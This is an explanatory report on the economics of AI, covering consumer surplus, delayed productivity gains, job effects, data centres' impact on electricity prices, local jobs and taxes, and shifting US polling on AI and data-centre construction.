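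Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025) applied the method to generative AI in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*. About 82 million American adults used generative AI in 2024, and on average they wanted $98 to go without it for a month. That makes the yearly surplus roughly $96 billion (82 million × $98 × 12, using rounded inputs). OpenAI's worldwide revenue that year was $3.7 billion. This suggests that users received most of the value of the early chatbots. The surplus is probably larger now because AI can do more and has more users.

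The $96 billion estimate is still uncertain. People tend to demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, and a few heavy users can pull up an average. A student might also want $98 to give up a chatbot because classmates would keep theirs, in which case part of the value lies in not falling behind. Bursztyn and colleagues found something similar for social media in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), where many students who demanded payment to quit TikTok on their own would have paid to have everyone, themselves included, quit. Even if the estimate is right, it comes to less than $100 a month per user, spread over small conveniences that few people would connect with a data centre.

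### Why returns may come late

The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, some years later. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) offer an explanation for such delays in *The Productivity J-Curve*. To benefit from a new technology, a firm has to redesign its processes, retrain its staff and clean up its data. This work creates an asset that will pay off later, but it is intangible, and national accounts mostly leave it out. The hours that go into it do count, so productivity appears to fall while the firm is investing. In its simplest form, with Y for everything the firm produces, U for the unmeasured intangible investment within it, and H for hours worked:

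measured productivity = (Y − U) ÷ H

Growth in measured productivity is roughly the growth in total output per hour minus the change in the share of output that goes unmeasured. For example, a firm whose hours never change might put 3 units of unmeasured output a year into reorganising around AI for three years. Each year's effort permanently raises output by 1 unit from the following year.

| Year | Total output (Y) | Unmeasured investment (U) | Measured output (Y − U) | Measured growth |
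|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | |
| 1 | 100 | 3 | 97 | −3% |
| 2 | 101 | 3 | 98 | +1% |
| 3 | 102 | 3 | 99 | +1% |
| 4 | 103 | 0 | 103 | +4% |

Measured output falls, rises slowly and then jumps, forming the J. The 4% rise in year 4 is as misleading as the fall in year 1, because total output grew by only 1%. The full model also tracks capital. In the later years firms use intangible assets that statisticians never counted as an input, so statisticians attribute too much of the growth to technology. After correcting for the intangibles that came with computers, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that American productivity in 2017 was about 16% higher than the official measure.

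The early dip in a J-curve does not show that AI will pay off, because the first year would look the same if the firm's reorganisation had been a waste. The American economy of 2026 also does not look like the bottom of a J, since productivity is growing at its long-run average. Investment in reorganisation may still be masking faster productivity growth, or there may be too few AI adopters to change the total in either direction.

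The classic case of a late return is the electric factory. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not reach half until about 1920, according to the economic historian Paul David in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one big engine drove every machine through long shafts and belts, so owners stacked the machines on several floors close to the shafts. At first many owners simply replaced the engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them build on one floor and arrange machines in the order of the work. Few would scrap a usable factory to do this. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, and David attributes about half of the acceleration to electric motors.

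AI resembles factory electrification in that a firm gains little from adding a chatbot to an unchanged process. But the two differ in ways that make the comparison less reassuring for investors. Customers reach AI through computers and phones they already own, so adoption should be faster than it was in factories, and a long wait would need some other explanation. AI hardware also ages much faster. Forty years after 2022, companies that replaced their chips every six years would be on at least their sixth set. Electrification is also a case people remember because it succeeded. By 1930, about two-thirds of American homes had electricity, and people could see the benefit of electric light without productivity statistics.

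Merritt and colleagues cite forecasts of AI's contribution to annual productivity growth that range from 0.07 percentage points, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to 3.4 points, by the consultancy McKinsey, whose figure includes other technologies. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that firms could profitably hand to AI within ten years, about 4.6%, by an average cost saving of about 14% on those tasks, and gets a gain of roughly 0.7% over the decade. The method is sound within its limits, but its inputs come from the AI of 2022 and 2023, and agents can now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. If firms could profitably hand over a larger share of tasks, the estimated gain would rise in proportion.

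In a middling case, AI would raise US output by the 0.8% the executives forecast, or about $250 billion a year in an economy of more than $30 trillion. That would be an excellent return on one year of capex at $730 billion, since the gain recurs, but a bad return on spending that much every year, and the hyperscalers plan to spend more in 2027. Customers in other countries would add to the gain, since the same data centres serve them. The argument that AI's returns are merely late therefore depends on capabilities and adoption going well beyond what executives now predict. You and Bye consider that possible if each advance, like the coding agents of late 2025, opens up a new group of paying uses, but they also think coding may have been the last big spurt. They note that if AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal today's world economy in about six years, so either growth slows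 or the economy changes beyond recognition.

### Gains and losses that are hard to trace

AI's most striking results so far have affected almost nobody's household budget. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Results like this may matter a great deal to physics or computing, but mathematics usually takes decades to reach a product, and by then AI's part in it will get little notice.

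The time AI saves scientists is somewhat closer to ordinary life. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said on average that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. Google co-produced the study and the figure is self-reported, so the METR trial is a reason for caution. Even if the figure is accurate, the saved hours do not lead directly to treatments. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, against 25% who said it had shrunk, because AI produces ideas faster than laboratories can test them. Patients would benefit only after experiments, clinical trials and regulatory approval. Other benefits are invisible by nature, as when AI finds a flaw in a bank's software before a thief does and the bank's customers notice nothing.

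Job losses from AI can also be hard to trace. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). Most of the gap comes from reduced hiring, and little from layoffs. The report names AI as a possible cause, but firms also over-hired in the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, and a comparison with a past trend cannot separate these causes. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of AI by using payroll records to compare workers within the same firms. The first version found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same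 occupations held steady.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found little evidence of a near-term drop in total employment. They did find a similar shift in the kinds of work, with routine clerical work shrinking and demand for skilled technical work growing. Larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforce, while smaller ones expected modest growth.

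A graduate who gets no reply to 50 job applications can't tell whether AI is now doing the work those jobs would have involved, and a customer whose insurance claim goes through a day sooner can't tell whether AI sped it up. People may guess at the cause from what they hear, and warnings about AI and jobs are more common than stories about faster claims. The managers Merritt and colleagues studied had used AI and mostly liked it, but their views of AI changed sharply when they heard about lost jobs and hardly at all when they heard about productivity.

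## What data centres cost and bring to the places that host them

People who live near a data centre can often see and hear it, so they notice its drawbacks more easily than most of AI's returns. Its effect on their electricity bills is harder to judge, because a bill shows the price but not the reason for it. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 43% of Americans said data centres were a major reason for higher bills. Whether they are right depends on the region and year, since a new data centre can raise or lower other customers' bills.

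### How a data centre changes other customers' bills

A data centre can affect what households pay for electricity, for power plants kept ready for peak demand, and for power lines.

Grid operators run the cheapest power plants first and call on more expensive ones as demand rises. In regions with a wholesale market, the most expensive plant running sets the price all of them receive. A large data centre uses power day and night, so operators need the expensive plants more often, which raises the price of all wholesale power.

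Some regions also charge for capacity, which is a commitment to be available when demand peaks. In one of them, the grid operator PJM serves 67 million people in all or part of 13 states, including Virginia, and the District of Columbia. PJM buys capacity at auction, normally about three years ahead, based on forecast demand. Every seller receives the same price, so when capacity is scarce, customers pay more even for plants that have run for decades. The prices below come from *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator. The last column shows the yearly cost for a household that needs 2.5 kilowatts at the peak (price × 0.0025 megawatts × 365 days).

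| Year beginning in June | Price per megawatt per day | Cost to the household per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $26 |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $246 |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $300 |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $304 |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $297 |

The last three auction prices would have been higher without a cap that PJM worked out with the governors of its states. High prices are supposed to attract new power plants, but in the July 2026 auction PJM bought only 525 megawatts of new or upgraded capacity, according to Power Magazine. Lahvis and colleagues blame slow permitting, scarce equipment for gas plants, and an auction that guarantees a price for only one year. Investors also can't be sure how many of the forecast data centres will be built.

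Joseph Bowring, head of PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, told the energy news site Utility Dive that data centres account for $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the $16.4 billion cost of the July auction. Their share of the cost of the last four auctions is 46%, he said. For the household in the table, 38% is about $113 a year. Many of these data centres do not exist yet. Utility Dive reported that the monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the December 2025 auction's cost to data centres, including $6.2 billion for ones not yet built. Customers may therefore pay for capacity that nobody uses. They will pay somewhat less than the auction totals, because some suppliers own power plants or have contracts at other prices (PJM, 2026).

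A data centre may also need new substations and high-voltage lines. If regulators spread the cost over all customers, households pay part of it. Some states and utilities now use "beneficiary-pays" rules, which charge the large customer that creates the cost, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, from Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy. In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises caused by data centres. Bowring thinks they can't do this under PJM's current rules, because data centres and households buy capacity in the same auction. He wants data centres to contract for their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction.

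Data centres can also lower bills, because much of a grid's cost is fixed. Suppose a utility has costs of $100 million a year and sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours, so it charges 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours. If serving it adds $15 million to the utility's costs, the average price falls to $115 million ÷ 1.25 billion, or 9.2 cents. If it needs new plants and lines that add $40 million, the average price rises to 11.2 cents. The price falls whenever the extra electricity costs less per kilowatt-hour to supply than the old average. But if the data centre closes early or never opens, the remaining customers pay for whatever the utility built for it.

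### Which effect has been larger

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) gives the most favourable estimate for data centres, which is that they lowered residential electricity prices by about 6% for the average customer between 2019 and 2024. Watten and Blanford work at EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its money from electric utilities.

Directly comparing electricity prices in states with more and fewer data centres would be misleading, because developers may choose states where power is likely to stay cheap. The researchers therefore used the 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Companies laid fibre-optic cable along the highways, and data centres need fibre, so states with more planned highway attracted more data centres for a reason that has little to do with today's electricity prices. The link between highways and data centres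 is fairly weak, though the researchers used a test that allows for this. A bigger limitation is that the method compares states, so it can't detect a price rise that all of them share.

Shared price rises do seem to matter. In *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) modelled 23 regional markets that trade electricity. They found that by 2025 data centres had raised wholesale prices by 6.9% nationally and by 15% in northern Virginia, and that trade had spread the increase to regions with few data centres. They expect the national effect to reach 12.3% by 2028. If wholesale power makes up 40% of a household's bill, a 6.9% rise adds just under 3% to the bill, before any increase in capacity charges.

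Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, studied counties whose utilities serve a small enough area to isolate the effect of a data centre. Retail prices there rose by about 5% after one opened, and by 3.6% for households. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, also found higher local prices, though the increase took years to emerge.

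Part of the disagreement is about timing. Watten and colleagues studied a period of relatively modest construction, and they warn that shortages of turbines and transformers could reverse their result. That has probably happened in PJM. The jump in capacity prices reached customers in June 2025, and average electricity bills in New Jersey rose by 17% to 20% that year.

Household electricity in Texas would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour if companies built all 371 announced data-centre projects there by 2030, according to one representative case in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026). A household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $16 more. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase and transmission charges for the rest. New gas plants near the data centres would reduce the increase to 0.92 cents,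 while exempting data centres from sharing transmission costs would raise it to 1.87 cents.

The 43% in Pew's survey therefore have a good case in PJM since mid-2025, but a weak one for most of the country before then. From 2021 to 2024, average American electricity prices rose 5.2% a year, slightly less than core consumer prices. They rose fastest in the Northeast and on the West Coast, and in California wildfire costs were the main cause. Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, whom Watten and colleagues cite, found in 2025 that states with growing demand tended to have smaller price increases.

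### Jobs and wages

A hyperscale campus typically costs $500 million to $2 billion and employs 50 to 200 operations staff, according to *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026). Whether it also creates jobs elsewhere in the county is harder to establish, because developers look for high-voltage power, fibre and land, and the places that have them tend to be growing already. Between 2003 and 2007, private employment grew 13.6% in counties that later received a large data centre, against 7.8% in other counties. A standard before-and-after comparison gives a 15% gain in private employment, but this includes growth that would have happened anyway.

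Bahar and Wright used a synthetic control to remove that head start. Their May 2026 paper covers about 770 facilities and 93 counties that received their first large data centre between 2008 and 2024. They compared each county with a weighted average of the 200 counties closest in size that had no large data centre, choosing the weights so that employment in the average matched employment in the real county in the years before the opening. Any gap that appears afterwards is the estimated effect.

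For example, a blend of 60% of county A and 40% of county B might track the host county's employment until both have 100,000 jobs. If the blend has 110,000 jobs six years after the opening and the host has 114,600, the effect is 114,600 ÷ 110,000 − 1, or 4.2%. The paper's average result was also 4.2%, less than a third of the 15% from the simple comparison. Wages rose by about 3%.

A synthetic control can match a county's past but can't account for prospects that only the developer knows about. In August 2026 the same economists replaced their earlier findings with a study of about 1,500 facilities. *New evidence on data center employment effects* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) compared places that got a data centre with places where a company had announced one and then cancelled it. Both groups had attracted a developer, so they should be more alike than a county and its synthetic control.

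Employment in data processing rose by 56% over the first decade and in telecommunications by 43%, but both sectors are small, so the gains come to roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Wages did not change, and home prices rose by 2% to 5%. The May paper implied about 4,400 extra private-sector jobs in the median county, while the August summary gives no figure for total employment. Even the smaller estimates could be too high, because there were only 52 cancelled projects and companies may cancel where prospects have worsened.

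Other economists find wider gains. Yue and Zeng estimate that data centres raise local employment by about 3.5% and wages by 5% in the long term. Nearly all of the gains occurred in metropolitan counties, which already have contractors, suppliers and skilled workers, and rural counties gained almost nothing. Yue and Zeng's method compares similar counties before and after a first data centre opens, so it may attribute to the data centre some of the growth that attracted the developer. Alvarez and colleagues try to avoid this by using historical features that made some counties suitable for fibre, combined with the growth of data centres abroad. They too find lasting gains in employment, with construction jobs concentrated in the early years. Data centres do seem to create local jobs, but rural counties have little reason to expect thousands of them.

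### Tax breaks, water and noise

At least 35 states offer tax incentives for data centres. A common one exempts servers and other equipment from sales tax. Companies replace servers every few years, and the state gives up revenue each time. Virginia's exemption cost the state an estimated $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year.

The exemption is worth that much only if it attracts data centres that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Hill's draft working paper, *Welcome the Plants, Question the Abatements*, cites research by the economist Timothy Bartik suggesting that business incentives determine about 12% of location choices, with estimates from 2% to 25%. At 12%, about $1.4 billion of Virginia's $1.6 billion went to investment that would have come anyway. The paper also cites a subsidy of $1.4 million per data-centre job in Illinois. If only 12% of those jobs depended on the subsidy, it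 cost nearly $12 million for each job it created.

Bartik's estimates cover businesses in general, and data centres may respond differently. Bahar and Wright find that incentives equal about 2% of construction investment in counties with hyperscale facilities, where power, land and fibre determine location. The share is 62% for colocation facilities, whose owners rent space to other companies. Subsidies may therefore sway colocation firms more, but colocation facilities bring fewer jobs.

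Water use and noise affect fewer people. Many data centres cool their equipment by evaporating water, and designs that avoid this generally use more electricity. Alvarez and colleagues found a sustained increase in withdrawals by public water systems in counties where data centres expanded. Noise comes mainly from cooling fans, which run around the clock, and from backup generators. It matters most when homes are nearby. In one neighbourhood of Loudoun County, Virginia, Amazon has built data centres as close as 50 feet from homes.

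### Northern Virginia

Loudoun County has 176 data centres, more than twice as many as any other American county, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans don't want an AI data centre next door*. Neighbouring Prince William County has 77. Both counties tax the computer equipment inside the buildings, including servers that the state exempts from sales tax. In Loudoun, personal-property tax revenue per resident, mostly from this equipment tax, has risen about 639% in 15 years, compared with 91% in nearby Fairfax County. Education spending per resident rose 77% in Loudoun, and average teacher pay rose about 40%, to $83,000.

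Loudoun's success is a poor guide to what a new host can expect. Bahar and Wright excluded northern Virginia from their May analysis because companies had built large data centres there before 2008.

Even in Virginia, voters have become less comfortable with new data centres despite the money they bring. *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers* (Halper, Clement and colleagues) reports a Washington Post-Schar School poll of 1,101 registered voters from late March 2026. In it, 35% said they would be comfortable with a new data centre in their community, down from 69% when the Post asked the same question in 2023. That 34-point fall is far too large to be chance. The 35% isn't directly comparable with national figures for support, because someone can be uncomfortable with a project without opposing it.

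Statewide, 56% of voters said data centres had a positive effect on job growth, but 57% said they had a negative effect on home energy bills and 59% said they had a negative effect on the local environment. In Loudoun, 51% said data centres helped to fund local government, but only 25% saw a positive effect on property tax rates, although the county had cut its rate by 30% in a decade. The Loudoun results come from 160 interviews, so each could be off by about 9 points.

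Terry Clower, a public policy professor at George Mason University, which co-sponsored the poll, found this surprising and said residents should look at their tax bills. But a tax bill doesn't show what a household would owe without data centres, and rising home values can cancel out a lower rate. Prince William cut its rate from $1.12 per $100 of property value in 2022 to $0.92 in 2025. The owner of a $600,000 house would have owed $6,720 in 2022. If the house was worth $730,000 by 2025, the owner would have owed $6,716, and might reasonably conclude that data centres had done nothing for the family's taxes.

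Views of data centres also worsened in parts of Virginia far from the northern cluster, so living near one can't fully explain the fall in comfort. Yue and Zeng found that opposition is more common where data centres already operate, which could reflect residents' experience or the larger number of new proposals there. Two-thirds of voters wanted to end the sales-tax exemption for data centres, and 26% wanted to keep it.

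Zhang and Siddiki report in *Data centers’ neighbors weigh in on how to manage them* that Northern Virginians have specific ideas about how to regulate data centres. Their concerns include transparency, zoning, water use, energy costs and putting power lines underground. They have good reason to be concerned about transparency, because Amazon has developed sites through a subsidiary called Vadata, and some Virginia localities have signed non-disclosure agreements with data centre operators. Bahar and Wright note that residents may not learn who is behind a project until construction is complete, when it is too late to negotiate over where the buildings and power lines go.

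## How opinion on AI and data centres has moved

The fall in Virginians' comfort with data centres is part of a national decline, most of which happened in little more than a year. Americans' views of AI soured earlier, in 2023. Pollsters ask about the two separately, so their polls can show when each changed and whether they moved together.

### Views of AI

Pew has the longest comparable series. Since 2021 it has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared, then rose to 52% by August 2023. It was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, according to Pew's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). The share who were more excited fell from 18% in 2021 to 10% in 2025.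 Concern among Americans therefore rose before most of the spending boom and did not rise further during it.

In February 2026 Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults what effect they expected AI to have over the next 20 years (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Forty per cent expected a negative effect on society, 16% a positive one and 31% equal amounts of both, while 13% were not sure. People were less pessimistic about the effect on their own lives, which 31% expected to be negative and 23% positive. Sixty-three per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

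The most recent large poll found a higher share of pessimists and a much higher share of optimists. ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed a probability panel of adults in October 2026. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) reports that 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. When asked about themselves, 50% said AI was good for them and 49% said it was bad.

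Almost everyone in the October poll took a side, whereas 44% of Pew's respondents chose "equally" or "not sure". If opinion was about the same in both months, pushing the undecided to choose added 26 points to the positive side and 17 to the negative side, which would suggest that people with mixed feelings lean slightly towards AI. The comparison is rough because Pew asked about the next 20 years and the October poll did not.

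Most people with strong views on AI are critics. In the October poll, 17% called AI "extremely" bad for society and 2% "extremely" good, compared with 15% and 3% for its effect on themselves. Majorities also saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems (73%), eliminate many jobs (65%), leave people unable to make their own decisions (62%) and increase economic inequality (54%). About as many people saw a high risk of human extinction (33%) as saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier (34%).

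It is less clear whether views of AI worsened again during 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's measure did not change between spring and summer. But *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) describes a dramatic fall in AI's favourability between December 2025 and September 2026 in surveys by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, also found a growing share who thought AI did more harm than good in their daily lives and in education. The results may differ because Annenberg asked about the next ten years, and people can come to dislike AI as it is now without changing their long-term forecast. Annenberg's two surveys were also only four months apart.

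Views of AI's environmental effects have worsened. In a July 2026 survey of 3,424 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, with the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's impact on the environment, up from 41% in 2025 (Labow, 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*). The share who thought AI would do more to hurt the environment than to help it rose from 33% to 47%. Only about 3 in 10 were as concerned about meat production or air travel (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI*).

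Meanwhile, more people were using AI. Pew found that 33% of adults had used a chatbot in 2024 and 49% used one in early 2026, although it changed the question slightly. About a quarter used one every day. Boudreau reports that a majority use "AI" at least once a day. The figures may differ because some people count reading the AI summaries at the top of search results as using AI. In Pew's survey, 60% of adults read those summaries.

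### Views of data centres

In early 2025 most voters had heard little or nothing about data-centre construction in their communities. The polling firm Change Research began asking about it that March, and opinion turned quickly in its online surveys of registered voters. The table gives the percentages for and against in each survey, from *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (Change Research, 2026).

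| Where the data centres would be | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the United States | 65 for, 14 against | 45 for, 42 against | 36 for, 53 against |
| In the respondent's local area | 51 for, 26 against | 36 for, 52 against | 25–26 for, 65 against |
| On property near the respondent's home | 37 for, 40 against | 23 for, 64 against | 17–18 for, 73–74 against |

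People are more likely to oppose a data centre the closer it would be to them. Some voters are therefore NIMBYs (from "not in my backyard"), who accept data centres elsewhere but not near them. In April 2026 local opposition was 12 points higher than national opposition, so NIMBYism can explain only a small part of the total. Most people who opposed a local data centre opposed building them anywhere in the country. By October about two-thirds of adults in the ABC News poll opposed new construction in the United States, and even more opposed it in their own communities.

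The clearest trend comes from Heatmap, an energy and climate news outlet that has asked voters the same question about a data centre near where they live four times. According to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026), 42% were opposed in August 2025 and about 43% were in favour. Opposition reached 51% in February 2026, 70% in May and 75% in August, while the share strongly in favour fell from 13% to 4% over the year. The August 2026 survey covered 2,045 registered voters, with a margin of error of 2.3 points, so chance cannot explain the 33-point rise in opposition.

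Heatmap's figures are not wholly independent of the table above, since Embold Research, which ran the August poll, is an arm of Change Research. But pollsters using other methods also found that opposition was rising. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports that opposition to a data centre within three miles of the respondent's home rose from 28% in January 2026 to 50% in October. Annenberg's measure of local opposition rose by 12 points in four months.

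Pew asked whether data centres were mostly good or bad for five things, rather than asking about their siting. Before the question, it gave a description of data centres that mentioned streaming services and online banking as well as AI. It surveyed 8,512 adults in January 2026 and 10,548 in July and August. The table combines Kennedy's comparison of the two surveys with the January results for people who had heard of data centres, which come from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 185* (2026).

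| Share saying data centres are mostly bad for… | All adults, January | All adults, August | Adults who had heard of data centres, January |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 53% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% | 50% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% | 40% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% | 20% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | 16% |

The last column differs from the first because a quarter of adults had heard nothing about data centres in January, and Pew did not ask them for an opinion. Part of the rise could therefore come from people who learned about data centres between the two surveys, but not all of it. If every American had heard of data centres by August, and the newcomers had answered as everyone else did in January, 40% of adults would have called data centres mostly bad for quality of life nearby. Pew found 49%. For the environment and energy costs, the same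 calculation gives almost exactly the August figures, but many Americans were still unfamiliar with data centres in August. So some people who already knew about them must have changed their minds.

Opinion on the economic effects of data centres has also worsened. In January more adults thought data centres were good for local jobs (25%) than bad (15%), and the same was true of tax revenue (23% and 12%). By August the share calling them bad had risen by 9 points on both, although the research on host counties suggests that data centres tend to bring some jobs and can bring a lot of tax revenue.

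About 6 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll, including most Democrats and most Republicans, also supported limiting the number of new data centres. But people still give AI little weight compared with other issues. Boudreau reports that 16% named it as a policy priority in September, more than double the December share but far behind the cost of living and jobs.

Concern about AI and opposition to data centres rose at different times, which suggests that opinion on data centres does not simply follow opinion on AI. Concern about AI jumped in 2023, when few people had a view of data centres. Opposition to data centres jumped in 2025 and 2026, when views of AI changed little in Annenberg and Pew's long-running surveys. The two could still be connected, because people who were already wary of AI may have turned against data centres once they learned what the new ones were for, without changing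 their opinion of AI.

### Compared with other kinds of development

People object to many kinds of building near their homes, so Gallup's figure for data centres is easier to interpret next to its figure for nuclear power plants. Gallup modelled the data-centre question on one it has asked about nuclear plants since 2001. In March 2026, 71% opposed a local data centre for AI, 48% strongly, while 53% opposed a local nuclear plant, 34% strongly. The highest opposition to a nuclear plant that Gallup has recorded is 63%, in 2001 and 2005.

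The two questions named different purposes, though. Gallup (2026) described the nuclear plant as one of the ways "to provide electricity for the U.S." and the data centre as a way to support AI. Nearly everyone wants electricity, while about half of Americans think AI is bad for them personally. Some of the 18-point gap may therefore reflect opinions of AI rather than of data centres themselves.

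In August 2026 the polling firm Public First asked 2,007 adults about ten kinds of development in their communities. It did so with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that wants more data centres. Public First had asked about several of the same things in January, for Politico. The table gives the August figures from ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) and the January ones from Plautz and Marshall (2026), in *What do people know about data centers?*

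| Development | Support, August | Oppose, August | Support, January |
|---|---|---|---|
| New housing | 58% | 15% | |
| Road or highway | 48% | 18% | 53% |
| Solar farm | 47% | 22% | |
| Warehouse | 44% | 23% | 50% |
| Wind farm | 43% | 22% | |
| Train station | 43% | 25% | 45% |
| Shopping mall | 42% | 26% | 49% |
| Office complex | 35% | 25% | |
| Power plant or electric infrastructure | 35% | 33% | 36% |
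| Data centre | 26% | 46% | 37% |

In August, data centres were the only type of development with more opponents than supporters. In January they had been level with power plants. The question wording changed from a distance of three miles in January to "the community" in August, which could have shifted the answers, but this should apply to every type of development. Support for the other five developments included in both polls fell by 4 points on average, while support for data centres fell by 11, so roughly 7 points of the fall were specific to data centres.

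Public First also asked about nearby land with no other viable use. Forty-nine per cent would rather leave it empty, while 33% would prefer a data centre. Even among people planning to vote Republican, 44% preferred to leave it empty.

### Why polls from the same week put opposition at 46% and 75%

Public First's 46% and Heatmap's 75% come from the same week in August 2026, and several other polls from the year fall in between. Reuters and Ipsos found 57% opposed in June, according to Traders Union's *U.S. voters show resistance to AI data center expansion*, and a Decision Desk poll found 69%, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). The newest figure, 57% of voters in November, comes from Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*. It does not show that opposition has fallen since August, because Heatmap's 75%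 comes from a different pollster.

The spread is partly due to how easily people can avoid taking a side. The next table lists people who didn't take one separately as "No side", which includes those who chose a neutral answer, were unsure or did not reply.

| Poll in 2026 | Support | Oppose | No side | Opposed, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, January | 37% | 28% | 36% | 43% |
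| Gallup, March | 27% | 71% | 3% | 72% |
| Change Research, April | 25–26% | 65% | about 10% | 72% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 14% | 61% | 25% | 81% |
| ITIF, August | 26% | 46% | 28% | 64% |

Gallup and Change Research have the same figure in the last column, but the other polls differ. About a quarter of respondents were undecided in both the Annenberg and ITIF polls, which were taken within weeks of each other, but opposition differed by 15 points, so something other than the neutral option must explain the gap.

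Differences in sampling are a likely cause. Annenberg used a probability panel. Public First ran online surveys for ITIF and, in January, for Politico, and those two polls found the lowest opposition in the table. If Public First recruited volunteers, bogus respondents probably inflated support. They could also explain an odd result in the January poll, in which 53% of people who said they lived within a mile of a data centre would support another one, compared with 31% of those who said they lived 20 miles or more away. City dwellers who are used to data centres may be more relaxed about them, but a careless respondent who agrees with every statement would also claim to live near one and to want another. Yue and Zeng, by contrast, found opposition more common where data centres already operate.

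Responses also depend on how close to home the question places the data centre. In Change Research's April survey, opposition was 65% for the local area and 73–74% for property near the respondent's home. ITIF asked about the community, while Heatmap asked about somewhere near home. Leaving out people who took no side raises ITIF's 46% to 64%, and the difference in distance might add another 8 or 9 points, bringing it to about 72%, close to Heatmap's 75%. This comparison is rough, since Heatmap also recorded some people as unsure and surveyed registered voters by text message rather than all adults online. Voters may follow local politics more closely, and people who have heard more about data centres tend to like them less.

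The stated purpose of a data centre affects the answers less consistently. Change Research found only a small difference when it named AI. But in ITIF's poll, 42% supported and 24% opposed building more data centres for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, while 31% supported and 33% opposed building more for training AI models. (ITIF's summary calls the 42% a majority, but it is only the largest group.) The two polls compared AI with different things. Change Research's other version described buildings that store information and process data, which people may still have associated with AI. ITIF's version named services that most people use and like, which gave them a reason to approve.

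Support for data centres fell much more when a question mentioned both President Trump and AI than when Change Research named AI alone. In January, 49% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 supported building more data centres in the United States, but 28% did when the question described a push by Trump to develop AI models by building them. Support among voters undecided about the midterms fell from 36% to 15%. Because the second question introduced both Trump and AI models, we can't tell from Plautz and Marshall's figures how much of the drop was due to each.

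### Differences by party, gender and age

Democrats are more negative than Republicans about both AI and data centres. In the October poll, 63% of Democrats and 58% of independents called AI bad for society. Among Republicans, 47% called it bad and 51% called it good. When asked about AI's effect on them personally, 57% of Republicans said it was good and 55% of Democrats said it was bad.

Republicans have turned against local data centres more than their divided views of AI would suggest. In December 2025, 47% of Republican-leaning voters supported construction in their local area, according to Change Research. By April 2026, 53–55% of Republicans were opposed, along with 73–76% of Democrats. In Heatmap's August survey, opponents outnumbered supporters by 43 points among Republicans, 65 among independents and 75 among Democrats. Republican support fell while a Republican president was promoting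 data centres, so party loyalty has not protected the industry.

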